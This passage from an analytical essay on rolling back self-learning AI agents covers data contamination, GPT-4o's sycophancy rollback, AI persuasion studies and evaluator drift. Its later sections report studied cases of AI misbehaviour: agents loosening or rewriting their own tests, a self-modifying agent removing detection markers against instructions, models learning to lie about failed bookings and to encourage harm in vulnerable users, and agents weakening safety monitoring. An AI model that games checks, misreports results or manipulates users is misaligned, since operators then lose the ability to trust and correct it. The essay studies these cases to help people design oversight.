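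Researchers still disagree about how reassuring this is. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Part of the dispute is about the definition of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a model has collapsed if its error grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares it with a model trained on the same amount of purely real data. By the second standard, even a bounded error is a loss, since it can end up 64% higher than in the first round. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) notes that the share of real data also falls towards zero under accumulation, but gradually, so a fixed real share is sufficient but not necessary to prevent collapse. There is less disagreement about pure replacement. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves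 that it makes collapse unavoidable in a simple statistical model, and finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

On either view, an operator has strong reason to keep the original records, but should remove the faulty ones. These results do not support keeping everything, because the errors in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' linear model are random and point in a different direction each round, so they partly cancel, while the refund fault pushes every faulty record in the same direction. Accumulation dilutes such records without removing them, so five bad days still make up 1.4% of a year's log. That might hardly matter for training weights, but an agent that searches its log for similar past cases could retrieve exactly those conversations whenever a customer complains.

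### Traits in harmless-looking records

Faulty records are harder to remove if records that look harmless can also carry the fault. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told one model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that was not a number and trained a second model on the remaining numbers. When they asked the second model for its favourite animal, it sometimes chose cats.

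Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open-weight models and found the effect fragile. When they trained adapters with LoRA, a common method, the effect peaked at an intermediate adapter size that differed between animals. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. Some combinations of animal and model, such as dolphins in one model, showed no effect at any adapter size.

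The system prompt also affected the result. Before training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model, the second model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% with its default system prompt in both training and testing, and in 97.9% with a ChatGPT system prompt in both. When Nief and colleagues trained it with one of these prompts and tested it with the other, the figure never exceeded 20%.

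They conclude that this is an unstable way to transmit behaviour, which is fair in general, but the conditions it needs are common for deployed agents. Operators often train adapters because they are cheap and easy to swap, and the records an agent learns from usually contain the same system prompt it uses in its daily work. The explanation also covers only open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's models too, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

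Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, so their results do not establish that a habit of granting refunds would spread in this way. But the results do give an operator a reason not to filter the log by content alone. Deleting every conversation that contains the word "refund" would leave thousands of others that the faulty version wrote. If the company trains an adapter on the log, it is safer to exclude everything from that version, regardless of topic.

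### Snapshots, marks and untouched traffic

The most useful precaution is to store a dated snapshot of the data with each checkpoint of the agent. If the operator restores both, the old version learns from the records it had before the fault. Comparing the snapshot with the current log also shows how much the data have changed, which the operator needs to know before turning learning back on.

Comparing the two versions on current data can give the wrong answer. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) points out that a model can do well either by learning the data or by steering the data towards what it already predicts. A version that has been live for a while may have an advantage on the current log because it produced that log. Testing both versions on the snapshot as well removes that advantage.

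A snapshot goes out of date as prices change and customers report faults in new products. Sculley and colleagues mention the same drawback for any frozen copy of an input. After five days the loss is small, but after six months the operator may have to choose between faulty data and obsolete data.

If every record is labelled with the version of the agent that produced it, the operator can remove one version's records and keep the rest. Shumailov and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could track model-written text across the internet. Tracking is much easier inside one company, because the harness can add the version number as it saves each conversation.

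The mark has to cover the whole conversation, including the rating, because even a real customer who types "thanks, that was generous" is responding to the faulty version. The opening messages are more likely to be usable, since customers write them before the agent answers. Keeping them would preserve a customer's report of a defective product while dropping the refund that followed. Marks become less reliable once the agent condenses marked records into summaries or skills, and they do not reach copies outside the company.

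Sculley and colleagues also suggest isolating some data from the model's influence. The company could have human staff handle 5% of conversations without the agent, but so small a share does little as a source of new training data. If the restored agent copies the whole gap from the log, the staff's conversations lower *k* only from 1 to 0.995, and 95% of the gap is left after ten rounds. With a 20% share, 82% is left. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) cites a result that agrees with the direction of this effect, in which retraining converges faster when part of the data is fixed and outside the model's influence.

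The untouched conversations are more valuable as a reference. At 5%, staff handle 500 a day, and about 15 should end in a refund. The same number of conversations with the faulty agent would produce about 65. The company would see the difference within a day, even without knowing what the log looked like before the fault. Training only on the staff's conversations would break the loop completely, but a problem that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would then appear in the training data about once every 20 days. At ten minutes each, 500 conversations also take 83 hours a day, the work of about ten people. A company that adopted the agent to save on staff may not want to pay for that permanently.

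### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The same paragraph mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but it lists feedback loops as a further duty, so the ability to restore an old version would probably not satisfy that duty. The paragraph leaves the choice of measures open and does not mention snapshots, marks or untouched traffic.

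The duty does not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment and law enforcement (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). An agent that assesses loan applications would probably have to comply from that date, but one that answers complaints and grants refunds probably would not.

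## Users who have changed in response to the agent

Customers may still remember five bad days after an operator deletes them from the conversation log. The fourth premise also requires that the old version still suits the users. In the refund example, a customer who complained last week and got money back may complain again this week and rate the restored agent poorly when it refuses. If enough customers do this, the rollback will look like a mistake in the company's own figures.

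OpenAI has twice had to restore a version of GPT-4o, which was the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, for over a year. In April 2025 it reverted a faulty update after a few days. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and users objected so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

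The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Most of the evidence before the release favoured the update. The automated test results generally looked good, though none of the tests used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's report, Willison (2025) considers the company's biggest mistake to be trusting the tests and the trial over those experts. The trial users may well have reported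 their preferences accurately, but they liked being agreed with, which was the flaw in the update.

The rollback restored the earlier model for everyone, but it could not undo what people had already done with the model's encouragement, such as sending an angry message. OpenAI does not estimate how many people acted on such advice. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if one in 100,000 acted on it, that would be 5,000 people. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases. Its reports do not mention removing anything that the memory stored while the sycophantic model was in use.

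The old version, though, probably suited most users as well as it had a week earlier. They had used the new version for about four days, and neither of OpenAI's reports mentions anyone asking for it back.

### The withdrawal of August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the removal within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to.

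OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It used their comments in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after two weeks' notice. By then, 0.1% of users chose it each day. Only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o after its return, so if that figure includes free users, the share among those who had the option was higher.

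The GPT-4o case involved a move to a newer model, but a rollback also takes away a version that people have grown used to. The evidence suggests that users objected for a mixture of reasons. If every objection had come from emotional attachment, the case would be a weak guide to rollback. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, 402 of 1,482 posts (27%) expressed attachment to the model. Other users depended on it for their work or objected to losing the choice. One comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected reactions in Japanese and English, complained that the new version reasoned badly and contradicted itself. Wu found a similar range of reasons in 61,846 posts, but all of them carried the hashtag #keep4o, so they are not evidence of how common these views were among users in general.

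Users' objections to a rollback are ambiguous evidence, because the restored version may be worse or the removed version may have changed what users want. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment to it a safety problem.

### Whose preferences should decide

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. Training usually assumes that a person's preferences are a fixed function *R*, which scores each action. The paper replaces *R* with *R*_θ, where *θ* is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change *θ*, so the same action can earn a different score later.

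In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If the system shows him one every round, his total is −100 after one round, 0 after two and +100 after three. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives in each round will convert him if it expects at least three rounds.

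If the operator reverts the system after five rounds, the original Bob would approve, but the present Bob would lose something he values. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single course of action is best by all the preferences the person could come to have. Collecting more ratings from Bob would not resolve the ambiguity, because both sets of preferences are his.

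The scores are also not enough to determine whether the change in Bob was good. If the system had instead persuaded him to take up exercise, which he disliked at first and then enjoyed, the scores could have been identical, and most people would think that change a good one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging a system that can influence people, and find a serious objection to each.

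| Preferences that decide | Main objection |
|---|---|
| The person's original ones | They can lock in views that the person would have outgrown |
| The ones the person has at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The ones the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing, so successful manipulation looks good |
| The ones the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help people to improve on them |
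| The ones at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | There may be almost nothing useful that the system may do |
| The ones that apply to the next step only | Harm that appears later does not count |
| One set chosen as correct, such as those of a better-informed person | Somebody has to choose it |
| All that the person could come to have, each of which must favour the system over inaction | Often only inaction passes |

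Because a rollback is meant to go back, the user's original preferences are the natural choice. They work well over four days but are harder to defend over a year, since people also change their minds for good reasons. Using them also does not prevent harmful influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes.

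The most practical standard for an operator is probably the preferences users would have had without the faulty version. These can't be observed directly, but the operator can estimate them from users who never received that version. If the unexposed users are content with the old version and the exposed users are not, the exposure probably caused the difference. This comparison is possible only if the operator kept some users on the old version, and it reveals little about any one person's preferences.

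The period over which the system is trained to please people also matters, but lengthening it can help or do harm. After the April episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, just as a longer view discourages clickbait. But the longer view also made converting Bob worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible sets of preferences. If the changed person would be more satisfied on average than the unchanged one could be, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change.

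### How long a changed opinion lasts

Their proof assumes that the person can never change back. If real people do, a rollback may need only patience.

Three studies of AI persuasion included a follow-up measurement. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed them with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave each person tailored evidence. Belief fell by about 20%. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran similar conversations with newer models and questioned 2,782 participants again several months later. In a separate experiment, they had a model ask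 people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

| What the conversation changed | When measured again | How much of the effect remained |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues) | 2 months | Still present |
| Political opinion, GPT-4o (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Political opinion, newer models (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5 to 10 months | 14% (12.9 points fell to 1.9) |
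| Willingness to donate (Hackenburg and colleagues) | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

The two results on political opinion suggest that an effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 39% of the effect survived each month, less than 0.01% would be left after ten months, the typical delay in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, but they found that 14% remained. The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough. Still, it is a reason not to apply to people the constant rate of return used in the calculations about altered data.

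A persuasive conversation can also do harm when its claims are false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that participants were largely unable to tell them apart. An operator who knows which false claims a faulty version made could therefore send the affected users a correction.

Waiting for an agent's influence on users to fade does not undo what they did because of it. In the charity experiment, the model raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with a neutral conversation. Months later, the participants who had talked to it were no more willing than others to give again, but the charity had already received the first donation. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by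 more than ten percentage points. Those signatures stay on the petition even if the signers lose interest in the cause.

### Weaker effects in ordinary use

In all of these experiments, the only purpose of the conversation was to persuade the participant. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to daily life by giving 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. Some of the chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

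After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. One reason for the smaller shift is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added prompts about the economy to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the people in the secret-persuasion group never saw it mentioned.

Fading may be another reason. The effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening within a week. Velez and colleagues did not assign people to these groups at random, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it. These conversations moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained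 three weeks later.

This result is the best evidence that a rollback can work well without repairing users' opinions. If a fault affects a subject that people rarely raise, most users will never encounter it, and those who do will mostly drift back to their earlier opinions. The result applies less well to a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which can affect almost any conversation, including those about the user's own life. Velez and colleagues had told their chatbot to be restrained and to stick to one political issue.

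### Habits that build up over weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a model every weekday for four weeks. They assigned people to versions of the model that ranged from cold and formal to very friendly. At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was 4 points.

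Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. People felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased faster with the friendly versions. People who had used those versions also finished the month more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points. Among 1,506 others who had only one conversation, the model's friendliness made no detectable difference to that interest a month later. Repeated use thus had an effect that was not detected after a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues took their last measurement when the four weeks ended, so nobody knows how long the effect would have lasted.

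In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found small changes in people's relationships too. After three weeks of discussing personal matters with a sycophantic model, participants rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral model. The sycophantic model's users were also nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends and family. The model kept no memory between conversations, so any cumulative effect was in the participants, and restoring an earlier checkpoint of the model could not undo it.

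Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. An operator who reverts a flattering version should therefore expect complaints even if the decision is right. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that the first weeks will be the worst, because people who used the colder versions came to like them better over the month. But nobody in that experiment switched from a friendly version to a cold one, and people who lose a friendly version may take longer to like its replacement.

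### Training on what users reward

Waiting for users to adjust works only if the agent isn't learning from their ratings in the meantime. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool's output and gave poor ratings if the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

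The researchers then set up a therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character. It supported their wish to do things such as take drugs, but gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before this training.

Removing the harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

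The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the users' behaviour was unrealistic. Still, the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, in models that already had safety training. It could therefore return just as quickly if the operator restored the earlier weights and kept training on the same users' ratings. A fault that affects 2% of users is also likely to go unnoticed both in a small trial and in an average over all users. The people it harms may then use the faulty version for months, long enough to form the habits that are slowest to fade.

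The refund example is easier in this respect because the fault lasted five days and most customers probably met it once. Their expectations may return to normal within weeks. But none of these studies measured what people expect after receiving money, and a refund may be more memorable than an argument. The company can check by comparing ratings from customers who dealt with the faulty version with ratings from customers who did not. Until the two groups give similar ratings again, the company should judge the restored agent by the unaffected customers' ratings and keep the affected customers' ratings out of the training data.

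## Evaluators the agent has changed

Customers are one kind of evaluator, and a few weeks with a flattering model can shift their standards. Test suites and judge models can shift too, and some are files the agent can edit. These shifts can undermine the fifth premise of the case for rollback, which is that the evaluator still measures what it measured before the change.

In a rollback, an evaluator must first reveal the fault, so that someone restores an earlier version, and then confirm that the restored version works. In the refund example, the agent loosened the tests that required it to refuse refunds, so they did not reveal the fault. If the operator restored the prompt and memory but left the loosened tests in place, they could not confirm the recovery either, because the faulty agent would pass them too.

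| What happened to the evaluator | Effect on calling for a rollback | Effect on confirming recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited its tests | The faulty version passes | Almost any version passes, including a botched restore |
| The operator retrained the judge on the agent's outputs | Faulty behaviour looks normal | The restored version may score worse than the faulty one |
| The evaluator broke without an error message | The score is unrelated to the fault | The score is unrelated to the recovery |
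| Someone or something switched off the monitoring | No alerts arrive | No alerts arrive, which looks like success |

### Agents that rewrite their own tests

Guo, Cao and colleagues measured how far an agent's scores on its own tests can drift from its real performance in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026). They had language models write programs that play Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, the model could rewrite both the program and the tests that scored it from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues then ran each program through a hidden evaluation under slightly different conditions, such as a game that sometimes repeats the player's last action.

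Running seven models on five games with no protection gave 35 valid results. All 35 ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but in 15 of them the final program played worse than a player choosing moves at random. GPT-5.5 finished Seaquest with a perfect self-score and no points.

Some models never found a good strategy and wrote tests too easy to reveal the failure. Others found one but lost it in later edits. In one run on Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a real score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its scores on its own tests stayed nearly perfect throughout, so an operator watching them would have had no reason to roll back.

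This can happen without the agent cheating. An agent that misunderstands how the ball bounces may well write the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests.

Guo and colleagues tried two rules that left the agent in control of its tests. One allowed the agent to make its tests stricter but not weaker, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial program. Under each rule, four of six models scored lower on Breakout than with no protection. A stricter test is still poor if its cases are unrepresentative, and a program can lose most of its skill and still beat a trivial one.

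### Rollback governed by a sealed audit

A sealed audit is a fixed test that the agent cannot write, read or change. In Guo and colleagues' version, software outside the agent's control plays hidden games with both the current program and the proposed one. If the current program scores *b* and the proposed one scores *c*, the system accepts the proposal when

*c* ≥ *b* − *δ*.

The slack *δ* is the larger of a fixed minimum and a fixed percentage of *b*. If the proposal fails, the system keeps the current program and its current tests. The agent learns only whether the system accepted the proposal.

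They compared this with a rollback rule that used the agent's own tests to decide what to keep. The table gives real scores on Breakout, where random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5. Each figure is the mean of three runs, and the number after ± is half the difference between the best and worst runs.

| Model | No protection | Rollback by the agent's own tests | Rollback by a sealed audit |
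|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Exceeded the time limit | 20.9 ± 9.6 |

The sealed audit had the highest mean for every model, but each mean came from only three runs, and Doubao's three runs with the audit were spread over 52 points. The main comparison also did not give every method the same number of proposals to choose from.

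When Guo and colleagues equalised that number in a smaller comparison of four models, the average scores were 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the agent's own tests and 15.4 with the sealed audit. Most of the gain came from having a rollback rule, and sealing the test added only a little. GPT-5.5 scored 19.9 with its own tests here, compared with 7.2 in the main comparison, which suggests that these results can vary a lot. The agents' own tests were sometimes good enough to decide when to roll back, but an operator with no outside measurement could not have known when they were.

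Hiding the audit's scores from the agent may also matter. When the system revealed the audit's numerical scores to the agent, Doubao's mean fell from 35.1 to 12.7, perhaps because the agent began to optimise for the audit. Gemini's fell only from 30.0 to 28.0, and DeepSeek's did not change.

A sealed audit can still make mistakes. In one protected run, it accepted a second version whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, although its real score had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later proposals, so the agent's real score stayed at 13.8. An audit also cannot supply a strategy the agent has never found. On Pong, two of four models stayed at the lowest possible score with or without the audit.

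The slack creates another weakness. The system compares each proposal with the current version, so small losses can accumulate. If the slack is 10%, ten accepted edits could each lower the score by a tenth, leaving about 35% of the original. An operator can prevent this by also comparing every proposal with a fixed early version.

### A limit on what the agent's own evidence can show

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on any gate that relies only on evidence visible to the agent, such as its test results and its own reports. Let *P*₊ be the distribution of that evidence when an edit is sound, and *P*₋ the distribution when the edit makes the agent worse. The gate accepts an edit if the evidence falls in some set *A*. It can make two kinds of error:

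- It rejects a sound edit with probability *α* = 1 − *P*₊(*A*).
- It accepts a bad edit with probability *β* = *P*₋(*A*).

Adding them gives

*α* + *β* = 1 − [*P*₊(*A*) − *P*₋(*A*)].

The difference in brackets cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions, TV(*P*₊, *P*₋), which is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to any one event. Therefore

*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − TV(*P*₊, *P*₋).

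Suppose the only evidence is whether the agent's tests pass, and that 95% of sound edits and 75% of bad ones pass. The distance between these pass rates is 0.2, so the rate of rejecting sound edits and the rate of accepting bad ones add up to at least 0.8, and no rule based on this evidence can get both below 0.4. A gate that accepts every passing edit rejects 5% of the sound ones and accepts 75% of the bad ones. To accept only 10% of bad edits, the gate would have to reject at least 70% of sound ones.

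The same limit applies to the decision to roll back, where the two errors are false alarms and missed faults. In the refund example, both the old agent and the faulty one pass the loosened tests. If the operator can see only these results, the distance is zero and the error rates add up to at least 1, which is no better than the operator could do by ignoring the tests.

An agent's own tests can still be useful if the distance is large, and a sealed audit may not help. For example, a hidden test of how politely the agent writes would do little to distinguish a version that grants improper refunds from one that doesn't.

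Wang and Qi measured the error rates of two evaluators on their airline tasks. A judge model accepted 10% of failed attempts and rejected 21% of successful ones. A program that checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions accepted 21% of failed attempts and rejected 12% of successful ones. The two rates add up to nearly the same total for each evaluator, but the judge would be the better choice where accepting a bad edit does more harm than rejecting a good one.

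With so few tasks, that difference could be due to chance. All four of the judge's false acceptances came from repeated attempts at a single task. Wang and Qi calculate that to show a false-acceptance rate of 5% or less, an operator needs about 59 separate tasks that the agent failed, and the evaluator must correctly reject all of them (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

### Tampering with the evidence

An evaluator can also fail if the agent controls the records the evaluator reads. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an experiment in which the self-modifying coding agent of that name tried to stop a language model from inventing tool use. Instead of running a test, the model would sometimes write a command and a made-up result. The experimenters had the agent's code add special markers to its record of each real tool call, then searched the model's own text for those markers. Any found there meant that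 the model was imitating a call.

One version of the agent removed the markers from the code, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The search then found no imitations, so this version received the maximum score of 2.0 even though the model was still inventing tool use. The best version that had not tampered with the check scored 1.67. An operator who kept the highest scorer would have discarded a partial solution and kept a version that had not solved the problem.

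The agent could not see the scoring functions during this experiment. The same paper reports that agents exploited the score more often when the functions were visible, so hiding them helped, but it was not enough because the functions depended on records that the agent's code produced. A sealed audit should therefore collect its own evidence, for example by logging each tool call inside the tool. The operator also has to protect the benchmark's contents, as Roesner and Kohno demonstrated by giving three coding agents a corrupted benchmark.

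OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring. An operator can detect this kind of failure by planting known faults. For instance, every hour a separate service could insert a test conversation in which an agent grants an improper refund. If no alert follows, the operator knows within about an hour that the monitoring has stopped working. The service that inserts the faults and counts the alerts has to be outside the agent's control.

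Pu and colleagues extend this concern to the procedures for auditing and rollback. If the agent can revise these procedures, a later edit may remove the operator's ability to roll back its changes.

### Judges trained on the agent's own work

A judge can also drift when the operator keeps retraining it on what the agent produces. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) studied the extreme case, in which one model both writes the work and judges it. In each of five rounds, the model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model on that selection. One filter kept the quarter of programs that the model scored highest. Another kept programs that compiled, a check that does not depend on the model.

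By the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder, a small coding model, only 32.0% of the programs the model selected would run, compared with 33.4% with no filter and 89.8% with the compile check. In the clearest case of drift, a model's scores for its own programs rose while its results on outside benchmarks fell.

The reason is easy to see in the mathematics. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the model writes program *c*, and *r*(*c*) the probability that the judge accepts it. Accepted programs then have the distribution

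*q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*) *r*(*c*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the overall acceptance rate. If the judge gives the same *r* to everything the model is likely to write, *Z* equals *r*, the two cancel, and *q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*). The model then learns from the same mixture of programs as it would with no judge.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs outside verification, but their results don't show that it is enough. All four models ended below their starting scores with every filter. On one of the two main benchmarks, three of the four did better with their own judgment than with the best outside filter. The compile check was independent of the model, but a program can compile and still give the wrong answer.

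A model judge can also work well if it stays close to a fixed standard. Song and colleagues prove a bound on how much the programs it accepts can differ from those a fixed reviewer accepts. If the judge's acceptance probability is always within 0.05 of the reviewer's, and the reviewer accepts at least half of the programs, the total variation distance between the two sets of accepted programs is at most 0.1. To check for drift, Wang and Qi suggest having people label a balanced set of examples once and scoring the judge on it after every change.

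Retraining an evaluator can undermine a later rollback. Suppose the company in the refund example retrains its judge each night on highly rated conversations. After five days, the judge has learned that a good answer to a complaint includes a refund. If the operator restores only the agent, the judge will give the restored version low marks, and an automatic system might bring the faulty version back.

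### Evaluators that fail without an error

Wang and Qi examined an approval gate on their own platform. Nobody had loosened or retrained the gate, a language model that scored each set of training data from 0 to 1 before the platform used the set for fine-tuning. Its instructions were to reward sets that drew on many tasks and penalise sets dominated by a few.

Wang and Qi gave the gate datasets with four levels of imbalance. In the setting the platform used, it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs. It returned the same score after they deleted every mention of imbalance from its prompt. Because the gate always produced a plausible number, people had assumed it worked.

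Equally flat scores appeared in 9 of 37 configurations. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, but so did 33 of the 37 configurations overall, so the count alone does not show that the model was responsible. On identical inputs, however, the two larger models' scores changed with imbalance and the smallest model's did not. When the dataset drew on six tasks instead of three, even the smallest model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.37 as the imbalance grew. A spot check on the six-task datasets would have suggested that the gate was sound.

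Wang and Qi recommend two tests. In the first, the operator deletes the property that the gate is supposed to judge and checks that the score changes, which took them 40 calls to the model. In the second, the operator checks that the settings the gate relies on are in force. Three of theirs were not, including the instruction that fixed the format of the judge's answers, which the company's software had been silently dropping.

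A more precise instruction also helped. When the prompt capped the score at 0.10 for any dataset in which one task supplied more than half of the examples, the gate's scores stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. With the original wording, it had never scored such datasets that low. Any change of model, prompt or request format can undo such a fix, so the operator should repeat the tests after each change.

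Chen and Feng (2026), in *MedForge-RSI*, report a silent failure that let bad changes through. Their system detects AI-altered medical scans. Over 20 rounds, it writes notes and image-analysis tools for itself while the model's weights stay fixed. Before keeping a change, the system compares the detector's accuracy with and without it.

A programming mistake put two inputs in the wrong order, so the scoring code compared two missing values for every image and recorded a match. The scores being compared were therefore always equal, and because the rule rejected a change only if it made the score worse, every change passed. A separate program measured the detector's accuracy for the published results and continued to work correctly, which made the fault harder to notice. Chen and Feng traced the fault after a log showed 100% accuracy overall but zero accuracy on both real and fake images.

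One configuration finished at 69.5% accuracy with the broken gate and 87.0% with the repaired one. Chen and Feng attribute the full 17.5-point difference to the gate, which is probably too much. When they repeated the repaired run with two new streams of images, it reached only 76.5% and 74.5%. The average of the three repaired runs is 79.3%, about 10 points above the broken one. The broken run also finished 10 points below the same detector with no self-modification.

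In another run, the acceptance test stopped working because the agent itself had stopped working. The system admitted seven changes in one round after each had passed separately. Together they made the detector call far too many images authentic, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Afterwards its score on the validation images was near zero with or without any further change. The test rejected only changes that lowered the score, so it could reject almost nothing once the score could hardly fall further.

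Chen and Feng responded with a health check that requires the unchanged side of each comparison to reproduce at least 70% of the predictions already known to be correct in that round. If it doesn't, the system ignores the comparison and admits changes that merely run without errors, relying on later usage statistics to remove bad ones. This fallback is risky because it admits changes most easily when the evaluator is least reliable. Wang and Qi's rule of refusing any change that the platform cannot evaluate is safer.

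### When an evaluator should change

Freezing every evaluator would prevent some of these failures, but operators sometimes have good reason to change one. Someone may discover a loophole in a test, or the company may start selling a product that the tests do not cover. Some work, such as writing a scientific paper, has no automatic test, so the evaluator has to be a model that can itself improve.

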